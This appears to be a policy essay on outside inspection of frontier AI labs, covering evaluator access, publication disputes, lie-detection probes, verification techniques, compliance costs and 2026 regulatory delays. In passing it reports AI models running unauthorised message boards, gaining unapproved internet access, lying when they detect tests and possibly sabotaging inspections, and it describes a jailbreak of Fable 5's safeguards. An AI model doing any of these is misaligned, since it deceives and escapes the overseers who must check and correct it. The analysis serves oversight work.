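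Labs have good reasons to keep outsiders out of Slack, where messages mix safety discussions with customers' problems and product plans. But staff often know things that no document records. OpenAI researchers, for example, told METR about the models' unauthorised message boards. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluators could publish a remark like that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or they could establish it by other means. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, they could report the refusal, which might embarrass OpenAI into cooperating.

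A more serious gap is that Transluce's contract doesn't let it publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will examine at least one. Apollo expects some of the worst dangers to come from internal models, and an internal model did most of the damage in July. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no government or member of the public has a right to see them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will report publicly what OpenAI refused.

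Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are credible and the work is valuable, but he thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role look more like contract work than inspection. That work may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason than an inspection would to believe they are safe.

### The dispute over publication

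In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The labs worried that published findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

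An evaluator who has memorised a training method can take it to a competitor whatever the report contains, so the worry about rivals is a good reason to restrict evaluators' next jobs but a poor reason to edit their reports. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. METR now works at both companies, so any ban on serving two labs evidently doesn't apply to whole organisations. Having lab employees watch the evaluators would also discourage staff from speaking frankly.

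The worry about trade secrets in reports is harder to answer. Another person told Reuters that evaluating a model's risk can require the information that labs most want to protect. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports, but it could still make the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment.

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table lets readers see how much of the conclusion depends on hidden evidence, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and publication would bring out that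 kind of disagreement.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike METR, US bank examiners have legal backing, as Karpf emphasised, and keep their findings secret. They don't need publicity, because their agency can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can't give orders, so most of its power comes from publicity, and a redaction weakens it far more than it would weaken a bank regulator.

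A lab that wants to publish less should therefore prefer a regulator with legal authority, which could see everything and publish only a summary. But secrecy has dangers too. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. Depositors could not press the bank to fix them because they didn't know about the warnings.

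Independence is another weak point in the comparison. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard for a company's auditor. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but they still exist. A public inspectorate could recruit more widely and rotate its staff, though it would draw on the same small pool of people who understand frontier models.

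### Whether more testing can replace access

Labs and evaluators usually argue about how much of a model outsiders may see. Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors could make up for less access with more data or more computation. Their auditors were neural networks, which they call probes. They varied how many of the model's layers each probe could read, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had.

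| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's response to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

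Access to the model's internals mattered least in the fairness task. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the error in the estimated gap between the groups by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. A lab that allowed enough queries could reasonably refuse to open up its model for this kind of audit.

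For the other tasks, the researchers used a score called AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie (or swapped response) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 on swapped responses, however much data or computing it had, because the developer had chosen a plausible false answer. The raw number behind the prediction added 0.08 to the score, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. A developer can easily fake an answer, but faking every layer that led to it would be much harder.

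In lie detection, access to the layer closest to the output raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90. With one layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. More data made up for much of the missing access but not all of it, except in Mistral, where extra data could fully replace the hidden layers. These results suggest that a lab could compromise by showing auditors one layer and keeping the rest of the model private.

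That compromise works only for lies like those the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because they became too specialised.

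The experiments support setting access separately for each task, but they don't establish how many queries could replace access to a hidden layer at the largest labs, so writing these numbers into a contract with OpenAI would be a mistake. The small classifiers took only five numbers as input and learned from artificial data. They show why an audit of averages needs less access than an audit for faked evidence, and that reasoning should hold for larger models. The four language models are a better guide, but the researchers trained the lie detectors on models they had instructed to lie. A frontier model that lies without being instructed to, and detects signs of a test, may have quite different internal activations. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, whereas a real auditor would have no answer key for picking the best run. However, a better-designed probe might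 get better results with the same access.

Better lie detectors can also reduce how much private material inspectors read. Suppose one in 1,000 replies is a lie, and a detector catches 90 percent of the lies but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest replies. Out of a million replies, it flags 900 lies and about 50,000 honest replies. If the replies come from real use, someone has to read tens of thousands of customers' conversations to find the lies. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent would mean reading about 45,000 fewer.

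### Managed access at chemical plants

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, keep and publish. The contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI are private versions of it, but states negotiated a more detailed one for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's Verification Annex lets the host of a surprise "challenge" inspection remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

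The limit on samples protects companies well, because inspectors can learn that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning what it does contain. The other measures are harder to copy at AI labs. A chemical plant can cover its computers and still let inspectors examine the chemicals, but an AI lab that covered its computers would hide the evidence inspectors need.

The treaty also lets a host ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings to enter. Inspectors at AI labs could choose among training runs in the same way. If a lab has declared 20 runs and described two of them falsely, inspectors who examine five at random have a 45 percent chance of picking at least one of those two. With six the chance is 52 percent, and with ten it is 76 percent. In the earlier race example, inspection deterred cheating when the chance of detection was above 50 percent, so examining six runs would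 be enough if inspectors could recognise a false description. The lab could keep the other 14 private, but if it used the same secret method in all 20, inspectors would learn the method from the first run they examined.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection. Inspectors regularly visit declared chemical plants, so managed access works when the host cooperates. Nobody knows how well it would work at a site that a rival has accused of cheating.

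### Twenty-eight ways to check a ban on research

Inspectors would need to see more of a lab's work to enforce limits on research than to enforce limits on computing. Around half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, according to an analysis that Scher cites. The draft agreement on superintelligence would require chips to be in a monitored facility only above the capacity of 16 H100s. Researchers could therefore develop many new methods on hardware that inspectors never see, although they would need far more chips to find out which methods work at scale.

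Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28, such as having world leaders publicly condemn forbidden research, are not verification in the usual sense.

Whistleblower programmes reveal very few of an honest lab's secrets, because staff have little to report unless they suspect a violation. Scher informally ranks them first among ways to find secret projects. One model is the US programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A lab could also have five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign statements that no forbidden research is under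 way. Inspectors would learn only that the employees had signed, and a false statement would require several people to keep the same secret.

At the other extreme, labs would have to submit research plans for approval before starting work, or let inspectors oversee monitoring software on employees' computers. Inspectors would then see training methods and product plans long before any rival did. A lab might reasonably accept this from its own government but refuse it from an international team.

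Labs might be able to show inspectors less if AI systems screened their code, experiment logs and research documents and passed on only the findings relevant to compliance. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs. But inspectors would have to be sure that the lab had submitted all of its code and had not tricked the model, and that the model was not trying to sabotage the inspection. The lab would need assurance that the model sent inspectors nothing beyond those findings. Even a brief finding can reveal a secret, since a rival who read "this code implements a novel training algorithm" would learn that there is something worth stealing.

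### Proofs that reveal only compliance

Daley argues that AI monitoring requires the data that proves compliance to be separable from the data a party needs to keep secret. A limit on computing is the most promising case, because inspectors need to learn only whether a run stayed below the threshold. Several techniques could show them this without revealing the lab's records.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | What can still leak | Readiness |
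|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Chip counts and utilisation logs | Total computing used | Efficiency, spare capacity and the timing of large runs | Labs have the logs; inspectors need a way to detect false ones |
| Hardware attestation | The software loaded on a chip, and the chip's own measurements | A signed statement that inspectors can check | When chips are active, and which sites run the same software | Some AI chips can sign statements about their software, but they were not designed to resist a hostile state that owns them |
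| Re-running samples of work | Sealed records of a run, then the code and data for a few segments | Whether the results match | The code and data for those segments, unless the second computer is secure | Feasible in principle; needs trusted hardware and exactly repeatable training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The private records of a run | Proof that a stated claim about the records is true | The claim itself, and the size and timing of the run | Practical for small models, but too expensive for the largest training runs |

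In hardware attestation, the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts work, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key. An inspector can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program, without reading the program. A chip with a suitable counter could also sign the number of operations it performs. A secure computer could add up the counts from 100,000 chips and report only whether the total was below the limit. This would prevent the leak in the earlier example, where a rival learned from utilisation records that the lab's software ran at 40 percent of peak speed.

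But both sides have to trust the key. A Chinese inspector might suspect an American manufacturer of keeping copies of the key and forging statements for American labs, while an American inspector might suspect Chinese engineers of opening a chip and extracting its key.

Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if inspectors may ask any number of questions. Suppose a lab's total is between zero and 7.8 × 10^26 operations. An inspector can narrow it down to about a thousandth of that range with ten questions, by asking whether it is above the midpoint, then above the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. An agreement therefore has to fix the threshold and the number of questions in advance.

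Inspectors can check declared work by repeating some of it. During training, the lab saves the model's state at regular intervals and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each saved state, which commits the lab to that version without revealing its contents. Inspectors later choose random segments of the run, each stretching from one saved state to the next, and a second computer repeats the training for those segments. If a run has 1,000 segments and the lab has falsified 50 of them, checking 60 gives about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. If it has falsified only five, the chance is about 27 percent. The method detects large diversions of computing more reliably than small ones, which is probably the right priority for a limit on very large runs.

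A zero-knowledge proof would let the lab prove a claim, such as "this run used fewer than 5 × 10^26 operations", while revealing almost nothing else about the run. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than the work it describes. Even a flawless proof covers only the records the lab put in, so an inspector still needs chip counts or spies to detect computers the lab left out.

None of these techniques would have helped much with METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A machine can report whether a run crossed a threshold, because that is a single fact. But it takes judgement to say how fast AI is speeding up a lab's research, or whether a model is likely to turn on its developers, and the evidence is hard to separate from the lab's secrets. Until someone finds a way to separate them, a person has to look at both, and the lab and its inspectors have to agree on who.

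## What compliance costs labs and overseers

The compliance overhead, K in the inequality, includes what governments spend on the inspectorate and what labs pay the employees who answer inspectors' questions. Labs already test their models for dangerous abilities, so a law that requires such tests adds only the tests a lab would have skipped and the work of documenting the rest.

### What a lab pays for

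| Part of the overhead | What the lab pays for | What makes the bill grow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Drafting, yearly reviews, publishing changes | New laws and new methods, but hardly the number of models |
| Tests | Specialists' time and computing | Each new model, and each new ability to test for |
| Auditors | Fees, and staff to gather records | The number and depth of audits |
| Security for inspectors | Secure rooms and computers, redaction | The number of separate inspectorates |
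| Incident reports | Monitoring, investigation, follow-up | The number of incidents |
| Legal work | Interpreting definitions, registering, disputes | The number of jurisdictions |
| Research staff's time | Hours that researchers spend on all of the above | Mostly models and incidents |

A lab that releases ten models a year needs only one safety plan but may need ten sets of tests. The plan, the basic legal work and a secure room for inspectors are mostly fixed costs, while the costs of tests, audits and incident reports grow with the lab's output.

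Salaries probably understate the cost in the last row. A lab can hire another lawyer within weeks, but an inspector will want to question the engineer who ran a particular training run, and the lab has only one such engineer. If that engineer's absence delays the next model, the loss belongs under the cost of delay and shouldn't also be counted in K.

### The laws in December 2026

Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* sets out the terms of the two state laws. The EU Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU AI Act, and a company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) explains the Californian and European rules to lab staff.

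| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | At least 10^25 operations |
| Size test | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | None |
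| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same | Write and follow one; publish it, possibly in summary |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the lab must disclose whether it used any | Same | Required for new frontier models, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
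| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A lab that has written a safety plan for California has done nearly all the work for the one New York requires. New York's shorter reporting deadline is a bigger change, because a lab with three days to report an incident needs investigators on call. The state will also make large developers register and share the regulator's running costs.

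The European rules look the most expensive. Evaluators need suitable access, computing and staff, and labs must file a further report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved. Their computing threshold is also lower. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 count of three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since many labs don't disclose how much computing they use.

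Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Both legislatures considered one and dropped it. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which it approved in 2026.

### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, would require audits nationally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below:

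- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety plan, register, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also retain a verification organisation licensed by the government.

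The auditor would check whether the lab had followed its own safety plan, but the verification organisation would have the much harder job of judging whether the plan was good enough. The U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The organisation would therefore have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much loss it would cause, which nobody can do well. It would also have to report at least every six months.

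The lab would pay its auditor but could not make the fee depend on the audit's result, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other. The lab could require auditors to work on its premises and could restrict their notes. Each violation would cost up to $1 million per day.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later action. Eleven other AI measures or versions of them may be further along, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

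### Where 17 percent and €400,000 come from

People often say that the EU AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI project, or that compliance costs €400,000. Both figures go back to a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission, which published it in April 2021. DataGuidance's headline, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, already applied the 17 percent figure to total AI investment.

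The study's 17 percent estimate covered only "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or decides who is admitted to a school, and only companies that had met none of the Act's requirements beforehand. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, appears to have multiplied 17 percent by all AI investment to get the figure Mueller announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that it expected only about 10 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. If those systems receive a tenth of the investment, that correction alone reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion.

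The €400,000 is probably the sum of two other estimates. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (a company's procedures for controlling how it builds its products) costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The upper setup figure plus one year's maintenance is €401,400. A company that already has such a system would pay much less, and wouldn't have to set it up again for its next product.

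Papers continued to cite the figures after the correction. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the €400,000 figure to "some AI systems and models" and cites the CEPS reply itself for a 17 percent overhead on "affected AI efforts". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats both numbers.

Neither number measures what the Act costs OpenAI or Anthropic for a frontier model. The 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, and the EU only later added duties for general-purpose models. A lab could also face high-risk costs, but only for a high-risk product, such as exam-marking software sold to schools.

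### Estimates for frontier models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the Act's duties for general-purpose models. It assumed that compliance for the smallest model in its table would require five extra staff for three months.

| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
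| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | About €824,000 | About €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The larger model uses 100 times as much computing power, but its compliance cost is less than twice as high. At 17 percent, that cost would have been about €340 million.

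The estimate is probably too low. The Future Society used the memo to argue for stricter rules, and the estimate leaves out incident reports and secure facilities for inspectors. Its allowance for outside evaluation also looks small next to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, not counting salaries. But even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be under 1 percent of the investment in the larger model.

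In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Three trade associations replied that the estimate was far too low.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) tested the official figures by asking three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the first year's compliance hours.

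| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (Claude and Grok together) | 400–580 (Claude and Grok together) |

Rinehart concludes that officials may systematically underestimate the burden, but calls all such estimates "heroic". The test is weak evidence for the conclusion because nobody compared the models' estimates with the hours real companies had worked. For the Commerce Department rule, the models' estimates also differed fourfold, and ChatGPT's was below the official estimate.

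Official estimates of compliance costs can be unreliable because agencies often rely on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely check it afterwards. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 estimates in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Estimates also depend on the assumed hourly rate. California assumed $56.40 for its risk assessments, while Rinehart found that outside consultants charged about $148.

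This dispute hardly matters for the largest labs. Claude's 1,140 hours at $148 an hour come to about $169,000, less than half the salary that Karpf saw Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs. But the rule covered only reporting. There is no good figure for what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the final EU Code costs a large lab, or for what the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments would cost. A regulator could get one by requiring a few labs to record their hours for a year.

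### Whether the rules entrench large firms

Fixed compliance costs favour large firms whenever a rule applies to every developer, as critics of regulation argue. If each developer had to spend $2 million on plans, lawyers and documentation, that would be 0.2 percent of a $1 billion training budget but 20 percent of a $10 million one. Costs that scale with the budget, such as tests that cost 1 percent of it, would not favour large firms in this way.

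Supporters reply that the thresholds exempt small firms. In California this is mostly right. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that peak, would need about 69 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, and a company that spent this much would still be exempt from most of the duties unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

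The reply is weaker in Europe, where there is no revenue test. By the same arithmetic, 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million. The Future Society put compliance for a model of that size at just under €1 million, or 0.42 percent of the €234 million it assumed a developer would invest. For a start-up that rents its chips, the same amount would be around 7 percent of its spending on computing. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies every year. The European AI Office can grant waivers, but companies would need legal help to apply.

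Higher thresholds would protect these companies but could let dangerous models through. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could not use that power to cover a small developer that found a much more efficient way to train. Developers may also design their models to stay below a threshold. Yew and colleagues note that Chrysler designed a vehicle in 2001 so that American fuel rules would treat it as a light truck instead of a car.

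Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. OpenAI's support for the bill, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, fits that suspicion because OpenAI can afford audits more easily than a start-up can. But the bill requires audits only of companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, so few start-ups would face them. OpenAI may care more about the clause that would stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency.

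The history of the state laws suggests that if large labs have captured anything, it is the content of the rules more than the market. Companies fought mandatory audits in New York, and the legislature removed the requirement. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Rules shaped this way would cost labs little to follow but would also prevent little.

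### Who would do the inspecting

Overseers can't buy expertise as easily as the labs can. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) for outside audits, defines four levels of assurance. Today's best practice reaches only the first, and the top two aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the lab. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly, but warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise if quality slips. They propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, as the United States did for company auditors after Enron.

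Lawmakers have evidently noticed the shortage. The EU Code excuses a lab that can't find a qualified evaluator. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would not begin until a year after the government had licensed a verification organisation with room for a client. Both provisions prevent a queue that would hold up releases, but they also mean a duty can exist for years without anyone to carry it out.

Existing inspectorates give an idea of the staff and money an overseer might need. In the mid-2020s the IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. Roughly €150 million of this went to safeguards, which means checking that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Just under 300 inspectors did this work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, had about 500 staff and a budget of around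 €80 million.

An AI inspectorate could start much smaller. METR and Apollo each assigned six people to one lab. Placing 12 evaluators at each of ten labs would take 120 people, and at $400,000 each, their pay would come to $48 million a year. Managers, secure computers and translators might double or triple that, but a group of rich governments could still afford it.

Finding the 120 people would be harder. International organisations generally pay on United Nations scales, far below what a frontier lab offers. AI evaluators are also still developing their methods, whereas nuclear inspectors can learn established ways to measure uranium. The obvious recruits work on the labs' own safety teams, and each one who becomes an inspector stops making models safer from inside a lab. A long cooling-off period before they could inspect a former employer would protect their independence but shrink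 the pool further.

Charging labs fees, as New York plans to, would fund the inspectorate without making it depend on a legislature's yearly budget. If K already includes the inspectors' salaries, the fees don't add to it, because they only change who pays.

### When common standards save work

A common standard saves labs money only if regulators accept it in place of their own checks. With N regulators, it reduces the total cost if

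s + N × r < N × c

where c is the cost of satisfying one regulator separately, s is the cost of the common assessment, and r is what each regulator still demands on top of it. If five regulators each require a $300,000 assessment, a lab pays $1.5 million. A common assessment for $500,000 with $100,000 of local additions in each country would bring this down to $1 million. If all five kept their own assessments in full, the common one would raise the bill to $2 million.

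For safety plans, r should be small. CSIS found that nearly all the rules it compared require a safety plan, risk assessment, safeguards and some publication, so a lab can write one plan and add a few pages for each jurisdiction. Incident reports are harder to combine because the rules define incidents differently. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the lab would have five days to report it under the EU Code. California and New York count such a theft only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would give the lab 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt.

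Having many standards can also make compliance harder. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that European standards bodies planned about 35 technical standards under the AI Act and that implementing one can take 6 to 12 months. Large companies can work on many at once, but a small one may have the same two engineers for all of them. A proposal described by the Council of the EU would simplify oversight by making the AI Office responsible for many systems built on general-purpose models, so that their developers would deal with fewer national authorities.

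The FRONTIER Act would reduce duplication by overriding state rules on the same subjects. This would save lawyers' time, but no state could then demand a stricter audit if the federal one proved weak. An international body could not override national law, so it would save labs work only if governments chose to accept its findings. Governments would be most reluctant to accept them for models with military uses. If the body checked national regulators instead of labs, as Trager and colleagues propose, most of the extra paperwork would fall on governments.

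## What is lost when AI progress is delayed

Oversight takes time as well as money. If an inspection delays a model's release by a month, the people who would have used it lose a month of its benefits. Losses like these make up B, the inequality's term for what is lost through delay.

A lab may have to wait while outsiders review a finished model, or halt the training of an unfinished one. A government may order it to withdraw a model that people already use. A ban, or just the fear of one, can stop researchers from starting a project. The loss from projects that never start is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows what the research would have found.

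### Reviews of weeks and slowdowns of years

Suppose a lab releases four models a year and each has to wait 30 days for a review. If the lab works on the next model in the meantime, every model arrives 30 days late, but the delay never grows. If the lab has to stop all work during each review, it loses 120 days a year and is a full year behind after about three years. A rule that covers only releases should therefore delay progress much less than a rule that stops training.

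A 30-day review holds up one model for one month. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 5 million in 30 days, but very few of them would have lived if that model had come out sooner. An opponent who blamed the review for all 5 million deaths would be using an argument about long slowdowns against a short review, which people often do. Supporters of a long slowdown make the opposite mistake if they infer from a painless 30-day review that the world could wait ten years with little harm.

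### The delays of 2026

| Delay | Who ordered it | How long it lasted | What is known of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to models before release | The US president, though labs take part voluntarily | Up to 30 days for each model | No figure; labs can use the time for other preparations |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July | Customers went back to older models; forecasters estimated the effect on Anthropic's value |
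| Pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | No figure |
| Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | No figure |

The 30-day window comes from the executive order of 2 June. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The White House has not published the scheme's terms, so outsiders can't easily check how much delay it causes. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish them, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In early November the administration was still refusing, according to The Information.

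The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is much better documented. Anthropic released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, to defend against cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

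The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order took a useful model away from customers without denying attackers much.

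Anthropic's older models stayed available, so for 19 days customers lost only the new model's advantage over them. If 200 million people had each valued that advantage at five cents a day (an invented figure), they would have lost $190 million. Some of the loss continued after the order ended, because Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

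The order also harmed Anthropic in other ways. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against it, Fortune (2026) reported. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, estimated the order's effect on Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. When the government lifted the order, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's valuation from about $627 billion to about $720 billion and left its median forecast near $1.1 trillion. These forecasts measure shareholders' losses, part of which could have been rivals' gains.

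Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a transparent process set out in law. It complains that the order gave no details of the danger and that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. A clear procedure could reduce delay by replacing some sudden withdrawals with reviews that labs can plan for. It would not prevent every sudden withdrawal, since Fable 5 was suspended even though US and British government testers had examined its safeguards before release.

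No outsider ordered OpenAI's two pauses. Axios reported the first in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The second followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both happened without international oversight, so any delay they caused belongs in the baseline used to measure the delay that oversight would add.

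### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

All of these delays lasted weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about human extinction, has made the most detailed case against delays of many years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive if they care about the length and quality of their own lives. He treats ageing as a disease that everyone has and that is fatal if untreated, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for it.

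In his simplest model, a launch kills everyone with probability P. Otherwise it leads to medicine that keeps people as healthy as they were at 20. Launching immediately increases the average person's remaining life if

(1 − P) × years of life expected after success > years expected without it

Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If that rate never rose, they could expect to live roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. The condition becomes (1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, which holds if P is below 97.1 percent.

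The general version allows life to be better after success as well as longer:

P < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable P would be 33 percent. Unequal access matters too. If one person in ten received the treatment and the others still had 40 years left, the average after success would be 176 years, and the highest tolerable P would be 77 percent.

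### How long to wait for safer AI

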